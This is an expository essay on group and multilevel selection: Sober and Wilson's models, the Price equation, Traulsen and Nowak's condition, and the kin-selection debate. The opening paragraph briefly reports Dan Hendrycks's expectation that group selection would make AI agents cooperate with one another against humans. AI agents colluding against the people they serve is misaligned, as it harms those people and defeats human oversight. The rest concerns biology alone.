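# Group selection and multilevel selection as explanations of cooperation among AI agents

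## How competition between groups can favour helping

Group selection is change in a population that happens because some groups grow or multiply faster than others. Biologists proposed it to explain how helping could evolve when natural selection should weed out individuals that use their own resources to help their neighbours. Most who defend the idea today speak of multilevel selection, in which selection acts within and between groups at the same time and the combined effect determines which traits spread. The same calculation applies to anything that copies itself, and the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks has applied the theory to populations of AI agents. He expects group selection to make them cooperate with one another and work against humans. Whether that follows depends on how the mechanism works, which biologists first worked out for animals.

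Fitness, in this theory, is the rate at which an individual leaves descendants (or, for a variant of an AI system, copies). Altruism in the evolutionary sense is behaviour that lowers the actor's own fitness and raises another's, whatever the motive. *Unto Others* (1998), by the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson, illustrates this with a parasite that has to pass from ants into cattle or sheep. About fifty larvae enter an ant together. One bores into the ant's brain, and the ant then spends much of its time on the tips of grass blades, where livestock are likely to eat it. The other larvae can then infect the new host, but the one in the brain has lost the ability to do so and dies.

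Such behaviour is a puzzle because natural selection within a group tends to work against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* gives the example of vervet monkeys, whose alarm calls warn others but draw the predator's attention to the caller. A monkey that stays silent hears everyone else's warnings and runs less risk. The callers are helpers, who put themselves at a disadvantage so that others benefit, and the silent monkey is a free rider, who benefits without helping. Other things being equal, free riders leave more offspring, so after enough generations calling disappears from the group.

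Sober and Wilson put this into a small model. A group has *n* members, of whom a share *p* are helpers, and everyone would leave *X* offspring if nobody helped. Each helper gives up *c* offspring of its own so that one other member of the group has *b* more. On average the two types then leave

W(helper) = X − c + b(np − 1)/(n − 1)

W(free rider) = X + bnp/(n − 1)

A helper cannot receive its own help, so it has *np* − 1 possible donors, while a free rider has *np*. Subtracting the first line from the second gives the free rider's advantage, *c* + *b*/(*n* − 1). This does not depend on *p*, the share of helpers, so adding helpers makes everybody better off but never narrows the gap. In a group of 100 where half are helpers, with *X* = 10, *b* = 5 and *c* = 1, helpers average 11.47 offspring and free riders 12.53, and the share of helpers falls from 50% to 47.8% in one generation. Deaths that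 affect both types equally then bring the group back to 100, and the share of helpers keeps falling until none are left.

Helping can die out within a group even when it increases the helper's own number of offspring, because selection within a group depends on relative fitness, which means having more offspring than the others. Suppose each helper gains one extra offspring for itself and gives two to every other member of the group. Helpers have more offspring than they would have had by not helping, but they still die out because non-helpers have even more.

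### From Darwin's tribes to *Unto Others*

In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Darwin granted that a man ready to die for his comrades would often leave no children, but he thought a tribe with many such members "would be victorious over most other tribes; and this would be natural selection". Many biologists of the mid-twentieth century went further and assumed that evolution works for the good of the species. In 1962 V. C. Wynne-Edwards developed this assumption into a theory in which animals keep their numbers below what their food supply could support, and groups that overexploit the supply go extinct. Maynard Smith, in *Group Selection and Kin Selection* (1964), and G. C. Williams, in 1966, argued that group selection is a weak force. The consensus that formed around them was that individuals breed much faster than groups replace one another, so free riders have ample time to take over a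 group from inside. Maynard Smith's letter also sketched a model, recounted in ProSocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection*, of mice living in haystacks that each start from a single fertilised female. Helping could persist there only if some haystacks held nothing but helpers. D. S. Wilson dropped that requirement in a 1975 paper, which he reprinted in his doctoral thesis, *A Theory of Group Selection* (1976). In his model, helping can persist in mixed groups, provided that the groups differ in their mix and their members periodically leave and regroup. *Unto Others* (1998) defended the revived theory at book length.

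### Two groups of a hundred

The book's central example keeps the formulas and numbers above, except that there are now two groups of 100, one with 20 helpers and the other with 80.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of helpers before breeding | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Offspring per helper | 9.96 | 12.99 | 12.38 |
| Offspring per free rider | 11.01 | 14.04 | 11.62 |
| Total offspring | 1,080 | 1,320 | 2,400 |
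| Share of helpers among offspring | 18.4% | 78.7% | 51.6% |

In each group, free riders average about 1.05 more offspring than helpers, as the one-group model predicts. Over the whole population, however, helpers average more offspring, 12.38 compared with 11.62 for free riders. This is because eighty of the hundred helpers are in the group where everyone does well, while eighty of the hundred free riders are in the other group.

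Statisticians call this pattern Simpson's paradox, and Sober and Wilson explain it with university admissions. Suppose 90 women and 10 men apply to a department that accepts 30% of applicants, while 10 women and 90 men apply to one that accepts 60%. Neither department discriminates, yet 33 women and 57 men get in, because most of the women applied to the department with the lower acceptance rate.

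### Splitting the change into two levels

How much of the rise from 50% to 51.6% comes from competition between the groups, and how much did competition inside them take away? The usual tool for answering is an equation that George Price, a former chemist and science journalist who had taken up evolutionary theory in London, published in the early 1970s. In words, the change in the average value of a trait is the covariance between the trait and fitness, plus whatever change arises because offspring differ from their parents. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, writes it in a form equivalent to

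Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

Here *z* is an individual's trait value, z̄ is the population average of *z*, and *w* is relative fitness, the individual's number of offspring divided by the population average. Δz is the average trait value of an individual's offspring minus the individual's own, and E is the average over all individuals. Each parent contributes to the next generation in proportion to *w*, so the new average trait value is E(w(z + Δz)), and the change in z̄ is E(wz) − E(z) + E(wΔz). Relative fitness averages to one by definition, so E(z) equals E(w)E(z), and the first two terms become E(wz) − E(w)E(z), which is the covariance of *w* and *z*.

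For the two groups, let *z* be 1 for a helper and 0 for a free rider, which makes the average of *z* the share of helpers. Offspring copy their parents exactly, so the second term vanishes. The covariance that remains splits into two parts:

Cov(w, z) = Cov(W, Z) + E(Cov within each group)

*W* and *Z* are a group's average relative fitness and average trait value. Mean fitness over everyone is 12 offspring. Group 1 averages 10.8, which is 0.9 of the mean, and group 2 averages 13.2, or 1.1. Group 1 is therefore 0.1 below the mean in relative fitness and 0.3 below it in its share of helpers. Group 2 is above the mean by the same amounts, so the between-group covariance is 0.1 × 0.3 = +0.030. The within-group covariance is p(1 − p) times the helpers' deficit in relative fitness, which is 0.2 × 0.8 × (−1.05/12) = −0.014 for both groups. The total is +0.016, which is the rise in the share of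 helpers from 50% to 51.6%.

A group's average fitness in this model is X + (b − c)p, so the between-group gain grows with b − c and with the variance of *p* across groups. If the groups had held 30% and 70% helpers, the between-group gain would have been 0.013 and the within-group loss 0.018, so helping would have declined. With these costs and benefits, and with helpers making up half the population, helping increases only if the two groups are at least as uneven as roughly 27% and 73%.

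Some theorists consider the equation empty. Gardner reports that Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues likened it to a footballer's plan to win by scoring more goals than the other team. Gardner replies that this remark is informative to someone who does not yet know the aim of the game, and that the equation is meant to define selection. He accepts that it predicts nothing by itself. This limit matters here because the split describes only one generation and does not guarantee the same result in the next.

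### Why the groups must mix or divide

Suppose the two groups stay isolated from each other. If each returns to 100 members after breeding, group 2's larger output has no effect, and the overall share of helpers is the average of 18.4% and 78.7%. That is 48.6%, a drop after just one generation. If both groups can instead grow without limit, by the same formulas group 2 makes up more and more of the population, and the overall share of helpers rises to about 59% by the eighth generation. It then falls, because by that time nearly everyone lives in group 2 and free riders are gaining there too. Helpers eventually go extinct in both cases. Sober and Wilson acknowledge this, and say the temporary rise in isolated groups is of little interest.

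The gain lasts only if the helpful group's extra offspring leave to found or join other groups. In Wilson's model, all individuals leave their groups at a certain stage of life, mix across the whole population, and form new groups. Many organisms live roughly like this. A caterpillar, for example, spends its time on one or a few plants, then ranges over whole fields as a butterfly.

Mixing alone will not make altruism spread, though. The pool in the example is now 51.6% helpers, and if large groups form from it at random, they will all be close to 51.6%, leaving almost no difference between groups for selection to act on. For many groups of 100 drawn at random from a pool that is half helpers, the between-group gain is about 0.0008 and the within-group loss is about 0.0217. Wilson's general result is that under random grouping, whatever the size of the groups, a behaviour spreads only if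 it raises the actor's own number of offspring, which altruism by definition does not do. Altruism needs groups that differ more than they would by chance, which means it needs assortment, a tendency of helpers to interact with other helpers more often than they would by chance.

Assortment can arise in several ways. Relatives may stay near one another, which is the starting case for kin selection theory. In Wilson's example, insects lay their eggs in shared sites. The females arrive at random, but each lays a batch of eggs, so a site that happens to receive an extra helper also receives all her young. The sites therefore differ more than they would if each larva had settled independently. Groups can also divide without mixing across the whole population. When a small group splits, chance can put most of the helpers in one half, but the halves of a large group come out nearly alike, so differences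 between groups persist better when groups are small.

The extreme case is complete segregation, with every group all helpers or all free riders. Free riders then have no helpers to exploit, so helping spreads whenever *b* exceeds *c*. This is also close to the only case in which biologists should expect whole groups to look designed for their own success. Gardner (2015), in *The genetical theory of multilevel selection*, argues that such design requires something that more or less abolishes selection within groups, such as members being clones or some means of suppressing competition among them. Otherwise, between-group selection can favour helping overall and still leave groups that work rather badly, as in the two-group example, where free riders spread inside both groups and reduce the output of each.

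### Two ways to count a group's success

Some critics accept all the numbers in the example but deny that it shows group selection. Gildenhuys (2003), in *The Evolution of Altruism*, points out that Sober and Wilson calculate the fitness of helpers and free riders in each group and add up the offspring, without using any value for "group fitness". On his reading, no separate force acts on groups, and helping benefits individuals when their neighbours are mostly helpers but not when they are mostly free riders.

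The first half of this objection is not very damaging. The between-group term in the Price equation can't be calculated without a figure for each group (0.9 and 1.1 in the example). But that figure is only an average over the group's members, so the arithmetic leaves open whether it describes a force on groups or a convenient way of adding up individuals. Gildenhuys's second point is harder to answer. Darwinian selection requires fit things that produce more of their own kind, and the groups in this model don't produce new groups. They dissolve into the common pool, and the next groups have new memberships.

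The literature measures a group's success in two ways, and Gardner notes that they disagree when groups vary in size. The more common measure, which *Unto Others* uses, is the number of individual offspring the members leave. The other is the number of daughter groups. Suppose one group's members leave 1,200 offspring, who settle in six groups of 200, and another group's members leave 1,000, who settle in ten groups of 100. The first group is fitter by the number of offspring, and the second by the number of daughter groups. Counting offspring is the direct way to tell whether helpers become more common. Counting daughter groups shows which kind of group becomes more common, and it makes sense only where groups descend from other groups. This happens when a group grows and splits in two, as in the model that Arne Traulsen and Martin Nowak published in 2006.

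## Traulsen and Nowak's condition for cooperation

In the two-group example, helpers started as half the population, already unevenly spread between the groups, and their share grew over one generation. Traulsen and Nowak set a harder test in *Evolution of cooperation by multilevel selection* (2006). They put a single helper into a population of free riders and asked for its fixation probability, the chance that its descendants take over the whole population. Their result is a short inequality that relates *b*/*c* to the size and number of the groups. Nowak gives a compact derivation in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (2006).

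### One step of the model

The population has *m* groups, each with at most *n* members. Payoffs are the same as in Sober and Wilson's model without the baseline *X*. In a full group with *i* helpers, a helper gets b(i − 1)/(n − 1) − c and a free rider gets bi/(n − 1). A payoff *P* gives a fitness of 1 − ω + ωP, where ω is the intensity of selection. When ω is zero, helping does not affect anyone's reproduction.

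At each time step, one individual from the whole population reproduces. Each individual's chance of reproducing is proportional to its fitness. The offspring is a copy of its parent and joins the parent's group. If the group then exceeds its maximum size, it splits with probability *q*. When it splits, its members are divided at random between two daughter groups, and another group, chosen at random, disappears. If it does not split, a random member of the group dies.

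Only individuals reproduce in this model. It includes no comparison between groups, and a group's chance of extinction does not depend on who is in it. Selection between groups results from births within them, because helpers' groups grow faster and so reach their splitting size more often.

Nowak calls this "group fecundity selection" and contrasts it with "group viability selection", in which helpful groups are less likely to go extinct. *Promotion of Cooperation by Selective Group Extinction* (2016) considers the second and drops the assumption that extinction does not depend on fitness. It argues that wars and famines can threaten a whole group at once, and that a group that exists because of cooperation becomes unstable when cooperation is lost.

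### Two contests in a row

When *q* is very small, the newcomer's descendants have either died out in their group or taken it over by the time any group splits, so almost every group is all helpers or all free riders. To take over the population, the helper's line must first take over its own group, and then that group's line must replace the other *m* − 1 groups. The chance of this is the product of the chances of the two steps.

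A standard result covers both contests. In a population of constant size *N*, a newcomer whose type has a small and constant fitness advantage *s* has a fixation probability of about

(1/N)[1 + s(N − 1)/2]

With no advantage (*s* = 0), this probability is 1/*N*, because each of the *N* individuals is equally likely to be the one whose descendants eventually make up the whole population. A disadvantage makes *s* negative.

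Inside the group, *N* is *n*, and the helper's disadvantage is the one that came out of Sober and Wilson's formulas, *c* + *b*/(*n* − 1), multiplied by ω. The helper's chance of taking over its group is therefore

φ = (1/n)[1 − ω(b + c(n − 1))/2]

Between groups, *N* is *m*. Everyone in an all-helper group has a payoff of *b* − *c* and everyone in an all-free-rider group has zero, so the helper group's chance of replacing all the others is

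Φ = (1/m)[1 + ω(b − c)(m − 1)/2]

A newcomer that made no difference to fitness would take over with probability 1/(nm). Selection favours helping if φΦ is larger than that. When ω is small, this comes down to whether the gain in the second bracket outweighs the loss in the first:

(b − c)(m − 1) > b + c(n − 1)

Collecting the terms in *b* and *c* gives b(m − 2) > c(n + m − 2), or

b/c > 1 + n/(m − 2)

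With many groups this is close to b/c > 1 + n/m, the form in which people usually quote it.

| Group size *n* | Number of groups *m* | Threshold for *b*/*c* | Approximation 1 + *n*/*m* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.25 | 2 |
| 100 | 5 | 34.3 | 21 |

With a hundred groups of five, almost any cooperative act whose benefit exceeds its cost can meet the condition. With five groups of a hundred, the benefit has to be about 34 times the cost, and the usual approximation is very inaccurate. With only two groups, no benefit-to-cost ratio is high enough.

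When the condition holds, a lone helper is more likely to take over the population than a lone carrier of a trait with no effect, but its chance can still be small. With ten groups of ten, *c* = 1, ω = 0.01 and *b* = 3, the helper takes over its group with probability 0.094, and the group takes over the population with probability 0.109. The product is 0.01025, slightly above the neutral value of 0.01. If *b* = 2, the product is 0.00988, slightly below it. Even with *b* = 3, a lone helper's line dies out about 99 times in 100, so many new helpers may have to appear before one succeeds.

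### Migration, more levels and more frequent splitting

Migration makes the condition stricter. If *z* is the average number of migrants that a group takes in over its lifetime, the requirement for many groups becomes

b/c > 1 + z + n/m

Nowak describes migration as the "noise" of group selection. Its effect does not shrink as the number of groups grows, because a free rider that migrates into a group of helpers restarts competition between the two types there. For a hundred groups of five, a single migrant per group lifetime raises the threshold from 1.05 to 2.05, and adding another thousand groups would barely lower it.

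Traulsen and Nowak also extended the model to more than two levels. Groups belong to clusters, with *m* groups in each of *l* clusters, and the clusters themselves split and disappear, though much more rarely than groups do. The helper now has to win a third contest, and multiplying in the third probability gives b/c > 1 + n/(m + l − 3). The extra level lowers the threshold from 2.25 for a single cluster of ten groups of ten to 1.59 for ten such clusters. The threshold would be lower still, at 1.10, if the same hundred groups all competed directly.

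The derivation assumes weak selection (a small ω) and rare splitting (a small *q*). Traulsen, Shoresh and Nowak later removed the first assumption in *Analytical results for individual and group selection of any intensity* (2008). Traulsen and Nowak also ran simulations in which groups split more often, and the threshold fell. A likely reason is that a mixed group can then split before free riders have taken it over, and chance sometimes puts most of the helpers in one half. The inequality is therefore sufficient for helping to do better than a neutral trait, but not strictly necessary, because helping can succeed at a lower ratio where groups split often.

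### One of five rules

Nowak's review lists group selection with four other mechanisms that can support cooperation: kin selection, in which relatives help one another; direct reciprocity, in which two individuals meet repeatedly and can return favours; indirect reciprocity, in which individuals with a reputation for helping receive help from others; and network reciprocity, in which helpers cluster together on a network. Each mechanism has its own threshold for *b*/*c*, which for network reciprocity is the average number of neighbours an individual has.

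To compare the five, Nowak reduces each to a two-player game. For group selection there are two games to combine. Within a group, a helper gets *b* − *c* from meeting a helper and −*c* from meeting a free rider, while a free rider gets *b* and 0. Between groups there isn't really a game, since a group's growth depends only on its own members. A helper group gets *b* − *c* and a free-rider group gets 0, whichever kind of group it faces. Nowak multiplies the first set of payoffs by *n*, the second by *m*, and adds them up:

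| Payoff to | Against a helper | Against a free rider |
|---|---|---|
| Helper | (b − c)(m + n) | bm − c(m + n) |
| Free rider | bn | 0 |

Helpers do better in the left column if (*b* − *c*)(*m* + *n*) > *bn*, and in the right column if *bm* > *c*(*m* + *n*). Both simplify to *b*/*c* > 1 + *n*/*m*, so rare helpers can spread under the same condition that lets a population of helpers resist a rare free rider. In direct reciprocity, by contrast, free riders are always stable once they are common. The rule depends on *n*/*m* because *n* weights competition within groups and *m* weights competition between them. With *n* = *m* = 10, *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, helpers get 40 in the left column and 10 in the right, while free riders get 30 and 0. Nowak also points out that help between relatives gives a matrix of the same form, with relatedness corresponding to *m*/(*m* + *n*).

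### When groups compete with their neighbours

In the 2006 model, a group that splits is as likely to displace a distant group as a nearby one. Most real groups compete mainly with their neighbours. Daughter groups and migrants usually stay close too, so a helpful group tends to have helpful neighbours, and much of its faster growth goes into displacing groups like itself. This is the cancellation effect, which biologists first described for individuals. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* concludes more generally that cooperation has to be more local than competition. Traulsen and Nowak's model meets that requirement as fully as possible, because members help only their own group while groups compete across the whole population.

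Akdeniz and van Veelen (2020), in *The cancellation effect at the group level*, compared two versions of a model in which groups sit on a ring. In both, individuals reproduce within groups, whole groups copy themselves (more often if they contain many helpers), and two individuals in neighbouring groups occasionally swap places. A new group can replace any group on the ring in one version, but almost always replaces a neighbour of its parent in the other.

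Two quantities decide the outcome. Let r₀ be the relatedness of members of the same group, meaning how much likelier than average they are to share a trait by descent, and r₁ the relatedness of members of neighbouring groups. When individuals are as likely to die from events inside their group as from the replacement of the whole group, and there are many groups, helping spreads if

b/c > (1 − r₀)/r₀ with global competition

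b/c > (1 − r₀)/(r₀ − r₁) with local competition

If r₀ were 0.5 and r₁ were 0.3, the threshold would be 1 under global competition and 2.5 under local competition. These thresholds aren't comparable with 1 + n/m, because *b* here affects only how fast groups copy themselves. The local threshold depends on how much more closely related individuals are to their own group than to the group next door. Local competition also tends to raise r₀, which partly offsets the increase in the threshold, but Akdeniz and van Veelen prove that the local threshold is always higher when there are more than three groups. They think global competition between human groups is hard to find. As an example of local competition, they give the Shilluk, whose settlements lie in a line along the Nile and feud mostly with their direct neighbours.

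The difference disappears when group events are extremely rare, the limit in which Traulsen and Nowak derived their rule. In that limit every group is uniform, and the descendants of one helper group form an unbroken stretch of the ring. Replacements inside the stretch change nothing. At its two ends, helper groups advance or retreat with the same odds as in an open population, so local competition slows the takeover without making it less likely. But if free riders are spreading inside groups at the same time, the delay hurts the helpers. The 2006 formula therefore holds under local competition only if group events are so rare that this spread within groups does not overlap with competition between them.

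Locality can also favour helping if the help crosses group boundaries. Ispolatov, Simon and Doebeli (2026), in *Evolution of cooperation in spatially structured group-selection models*, simulated a thousand groups on a ring in which a cooperative group takes a loss and the groups on either side receive the benefit, so cooperation is at a disadvantage both within and between groups. Cooperation disappeared when the most successful groups anywhere on the ring split and replaced a random neighbour, even with selection inside groups switched off. It could persist when the splitting group replaced the worse-off of its two neighbours, or when a group died at random and its better-off neighbour filled the gap. On a square grid, with a benefit 4.5 times the loss, the average level of cooperation settled at 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, and at 0.51 when selection within groups was twice as strong.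 These results are compatible with Akdeniz and van Veelen's because in their model a helpful group keeps the benefit and does best against distant groups, whereas here the benefit goes to adjacent groups and a cooperative group can make up its loss only by having cooperative neighbours.

In a broader set of simulations, competition between groups did not reliably support cooperation on its own. Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2024), in *Super-additive cooperation*, modelled groups of 24 in which 8 or 16 members migrated every generation and anything one individual gave another was doubled. Groups quickly became too similar for competition to select between them, and cooperative groups could compete with one another. The first problem is expected under the 2006 rule. Taken at face value, the rule requires a benefit-to-cost ratio above 9 if a group admits eight migrants in its lifetime,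 and doubling a gift gives a ratio of 2.

Repeated interaction by itself did no better. Strategies that respond generously to stingy partners and stingily to generous ones kept invading, and were then replaced by strategies that gradually reduce cooperation. But combining repeated interaction with group competition often produced individuals who reciprocated generously within their own group and ungenerously outside it. Efferson and colleagues found the same pattern in an experiment with people in Papua New Guinea.

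## Whether group selection is kin selection under another name

Akdeniz and van Veelen stated their thresholds for competing groups in terms of relatedness, a quantity from kin selection theory. In kin selection, helping spreads because its benefits go to individuals likely to carry the same trait. Many biologists think kin selection and group selection are two descriptions of the same process. If they are right, and if kin selection needs actual kin, competition between groups could do little to spread helping in a population without families. Whether kin selection needs actual kin depends on what relatedness means.

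### Hamilton's rule and the two groups

The biologist W. D. Hamilton proposed in 1964 that selection favours helping when

rb > c

Here *b* and *c* are the benefit and cost of helping, as before, and *r* is the relatedness between the helper and whoever receives the help. Full siblings have an *r* of one half, so selection favors helping a sibling if the benefit is more than twice the cost. Siblings matter because they inherit from the same parents and so tend to carry the same traits, but the rule applies whatever the cause of that tendency. Van Veelen (2009), in *Group selection, kin selection, altruism and cooperation*, defines *r* as the probability that a random groupmate of a helper is also a helper, minus the probability that a random groupmate of a free rider is a helper.

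In Sober and Wilson's example, two groups of 100 contain 20 and 80 helpers. A fifth of all helpers live in the first group, where 19 of their 99 companions help, and the rest live in the second, where 79 of 99 do. A helper therefore has a 67.7% chance of a helpful companion, compared with 32.3% for a free rider. The difference gives an *r* of about 0.354, calculated without any information about parentage.

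With *b* = 5 and *c* = 1, *rb* − *c* is 0.77, which is exactly the helpers' lead in average offspring (12.38 against 11.62). To turn this into a change in the share of helpers, multiply by p(1 − p), which is 0.25 here, and divide by the average number of offspring, 12:

0.25 × (0.354 × 5 − 1) / 12 = 0.016

The group accounting gave the same figure. The two methods also agree on when helping fails. Groups with 30% and 70% helpers have an *r* of 0.15, below the 0.2 that these costs and benefits require. Groups formed at random have an *r* of zero, so the helper loses *c*.

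The results agree because *r* measures the share of the population's variation that lies between groups. In the example, the between-group variance is 0.09 out of a total of 0.25, or 36%. Excluding each individual from the count of its own companions lowers this share to 35.4%.

The two calculations therefore predict the same change when given the same costs, benefits and group make-up. Neither includes the reason the helpers ended up together. Relatives may have stayed near home, or helpers may have sought one another out, and *r* would be 0.354 either way. The agreement also doesn't resolve Gildenhuys's doubt about whether any separate force acts on groups.

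### The argument over the 2006 model

Traulsen and Nowak thought their model went beyond kin selection. They wrote that kin selection seemed an inappropriate interpretation where groups consist of unrelated individuals who learn their strategies. They also said it would be interesting to see their condition derived by the methods of kin selection. They thought this would be difficult because those methods are usually used to test whether a strategy is stable once it is common, and that stability does not determine what happens in a finite population.

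Lehmann, Keller and colleagues (2007), in *Group selection and kin selection: Two concepts but one process*, answered the challenge using a version of kin selection theory built for finite populations. They kept every assumption of the 2006 model. Each group is uniform by the time it splits, so all its members then descend from one ancestor and their relatedness is 1. Lehmann and colleagues added the effects of selection within groups and between them. In the fast contests within groups, only an individual's effect on its own relative success matters, and helping loses. In the slow contest between groups, the behaviour of the whole group also counts, weighted by a relatedness of 1. The sum gave exactly Traulsen and Nowak's condition, *b*/*c* > 1 + *n*/(*m* − 2), along with their version for migration.

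Nowak had matched the same model to a relatedness of *m*/(*m* + *n*), which also turns *rb* > *c* into *b*/*c* > 1 + *n*/*m*. The two values of *r* are compatible because Nowak's smaller value already includes the losses inside groups, which Lehmann and colleagues count separately. A model's relatedness therefore depends on how one divides up the calculation.

Lehmann and colleagues then changed the life cycle to one more common in kin selection theory. All adults breed at once and then die, groups leave daughter groups in proportion to their fertility, and individuals migrate in every generation. Relatedness is below 1 and falls as migration increases. The condition is still 1 + *n*/*m*, plus a term for the number of migrants. They argue that helping succeeds in both models because groups compete across the whole population, which avoids the cancellation effect. If individuals competed locally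 instead, in a population where each generation replaces the last, the cancellation would be complete.

They concluded that talk of a separate mechanism would bring "confusion in a domain of knowledge that was rather clear 20 years ago". They have the stronger case on the model itself. Newborns join their parents' groups, so the members of a group are relatives with recent ancestors in common. Traulsen and Nowak's remark about learning raises a different case, in which individuals copy their groupmates and a strategy's "descendants" are its imitators. The same arithmetic gives the same *r*, but the members of a group may have no ancestors in common.

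### What counts as kin

Whether to call that kin selection depends on the definition, and biologists have used two. In *Social semantics*, West, Griffin and Gardner (2007) distinguish a narrow sense, in which individuals share a trait because they share ancestors, from a broad one, in which they share the relevant gene for any reason. Only the broad sense covers "greenbeards", hypothetical genes that produce both a visible mark, such as a green beard, and a tendency to help others with the same mark. West and colleagues adopt the broad sense but think the choice rarely matters in practice, because shared ancestry is by far the most common reason individuals share the gene.

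They also distinguish Wynne-Edwards's group selection, which they consider rare or nonexistent in nature, from Wilson's newer version, which they consider mathematically identical to kin selection. They add that wherever researchers have applied both Wilson's version and kin selection to the same problem, the results have agreed.

West and colleagues prefer kin selection mostly for practical reasons. Its models are easier to build, and field biologists can estimate relatedness from genes. It separates the benefits a helper gets back for itself from those that reach its relatives, which group selection models tend to merge. It also yields a simple principle, that evolved individuals should act as if to maximise their inclusive fitness, which counts effects on others' offspring in proportion to relatedness. West and colleagues warn that people who look for a similar principle in group selection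 can slide back into thinking that animals act for the good of the species.

Imitation explains how a behaviour passes from one individual to another, but we still have to explain what made the behaviour successful enough to be worth imitating. Selection can still occur among learned strategies, since a strategy can spread by making its users worth copying.

### Where the rule breaks down

Group selection is kin selection under another name, without qualification, only when the effects of helping add up. Van Veelen proved that Hamilton's rule gives the right direction of change if each helper adds the same amount to its companions' fitness, however many others are helping. Sober and Wilson's groups meet this condition. Many real cases don't, because two helpers together may achieve more or less than twice what one achieves alone.

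In van Veelen's first counterexample, individuals interact in pairs. Two helpers get 2.5 each, and two free riders get 1 each. When a helper meets a free rider, the helper gets 0 and the free rider gets 3. Suppose nearly everyone helps and *r* is 0.22. A helper gets 2.5 more from meeting another helper than from meeting a free rider, so *b* is 2.5. Helping a helper yields 0.5 less than free riding on one, so *c* is 0.5. Then *rb* − *c* is 0.22 × 2.5 − 0.5 = 0.05, which suggests that free riders can't invade. But they can, because a rare free rider meets another free rider 22% of the time and a helper 78% of the time, for an average of 2.56, while helpers get 2.5. Hamilton's rule fails here because it estimates the payoff to two free riders by adding up the separate effects of each one's free riding, which gives 0.5 instead of the actual 1.

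In pairs, relatedness is at least still the right thing to measure, and a corrected formula can use it. In larger groups it may not be. Van Veelen considers groups of three in which a helper gets 1 if all three help and −1 otherwise, while a free rider always gets 0. Here are two populations of ten such groups:

| | Groups with 0, 1, 2 and 3 helpers | Helpers whose two companions both help | Average payoff from helping |
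|---|---|---|---|
| Population A | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 6 of 15 | −0.2 |
| Population B | 1, 6, 0, 3 | 9 of 15 | +0.2 |

In both populations, half the individuals help and *r* is 0.2. Helping declines in A but spreads in B because its success depends on the chance that both companions help, which *r* does not measure.

Letting *b* and *c* be statistical averages fitted to the current population rescues the rule, which then holds for both A and B. But since *r* is the same in both, *b* or *c* has to differ between them even though the game is the same, so nobody can work out the costs and benefits from the game alone. The rescued rule is always true for much the same reason that the Price equation is, and it has the same limitation as a tool for prediction.

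Van Veelen holds that group selection and kin selection are both correct for additive models, and that each contains an insight the other lacks. A researcher can still use group selection when payoffs are non-additive, by comparing gains between groups with losses within them, but has to know the full distribution of helpers across groups.

### Assortment without kin

Fletcher and Doebeli (2009), in *A simple and general explanation for the evolution of altruism*, argue that group selection and kin selection are two ways of accounting for the same fitness effects. One can credit a benefit to the individual that gives it, as inclusive fitness does, or to the one that receives it, and the total is the same as long as the benefit is counted only once. In their view, altruism requires assortment, meaning that carriers of the helping trait must receive more help from others than non-carriers do,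 by enough to make up for the fitness they lose by helping. If every group contained exactly one helper, free riders would receive help and helpers would not, so helpers would always do worse.

They support this with a thought experiment about bacteria. Two different genes, A and B, each make a bacterium produce an enzyme that benefits its partner. An experimenter always pairs a carrier of A with a carrier of B, and pairs the bacteria that have neither gene together. Carriers therefore never help others with the same gene. Both genes still spread, because their carriers always get help and the other bacteria never do. Even helping that kills the helper can evolve this way, as long as only some carriers of the gene do it.

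Fletcher and Doebeli admit that the example is very artificial, because somebody has to do the pairing, whereas in nature it usually results from common descent. But the example shows that help need not go to copies of the gene that causes it, although even the broad definition of kin selection assumes that it does. They also count reciprocity as a form of assortment, because an individual who helps only those who helped last time will receive more help than a free rider does, even if partners meet at random. Because the account is so general, assortment explains nothing until someone has found what produces it, and Fletcher and Doebeli consider that the real problem of altruism.

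### The 2010 paper and its critics

The argument intensified in 2010, when *Nature* published *The evolution of eusociality* by Nowak, the mathematical biologist Corina Tarnita and the ant specialist E. O. Wilson. Eusocial animals, such as ants and honeybees, live in colonies where most members raise the offspring of a few. Biologists had long treated eusociality as the great success of kin selection theory. Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson argued that inclusive fitness works only under restrictive assumptions, such as that effects are small and add up, and that ordinary models of natural selection in structured populations can explain eusociality without it. They saw close relatedness as a consequence of how colonies form, when offspring stay at the nest, and not as the cause of eusociality.

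More than 130 biologists signed a reply, published in *Nature* in 2011, arguing that inclusive fitness is as general as natural selection itself and that the 2010 paper misrepresented a large body of evidence. Their examples included studies of sex ratios, in which biologists used kin selection to make predictions and then tested them in insects. Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson maintained their position.

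The number of signatures shows where most specialists stood, but it doesn't resolve the mathematical point. The two sides were also partly defending different claims, since a theory can guide decades of good fieldwork and still fail as an exact rule when effects aren't additive. Van Veelen was still working on this problem in 2025, when *The general version of Hamilton's rule* replaced the single rule with a family of rules. The classic *rb* > *c* is the rule for additive effects, and more complicated interactions need further terms.

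### Breeding from whole groups

Experiments can at least show whether selection on groups has any effect. In the 1970s the biologist Michael Wade bred flour beetles by choosing whole groups, some for large populations and others for small ones. *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* reports that after nine rounds, the groups selected for large populations averaged 178 beetles and those selected for small ones averaged 20. Some evidence suggests that selection within the groups opposed the increase. According to *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, Wade had formed the groups at random, and selecting individuals had no such effect on population size.

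The hen experiment had more commercial appeal. Hens in shared cages peck and sometimes kill one another, so farmers trim their beaks. William Muir began selecting a line of White Leghorns in 1982, and *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (1996) describes the results. He put all the daughters of one father in a cage together, and kept or rejected each family as a unit. He compared this line with an unselected line in single-bird cages.

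| Selected line in shared cages | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Hens dying within the year | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average days survived | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per hen per day | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |

By the sixth generation, the hens in shared cages died no more often than the unselected hens living alone (9.1%). Most of the extra eggs came from the hens living about twice as long, though they also laid about 30% more on the days they were alive.

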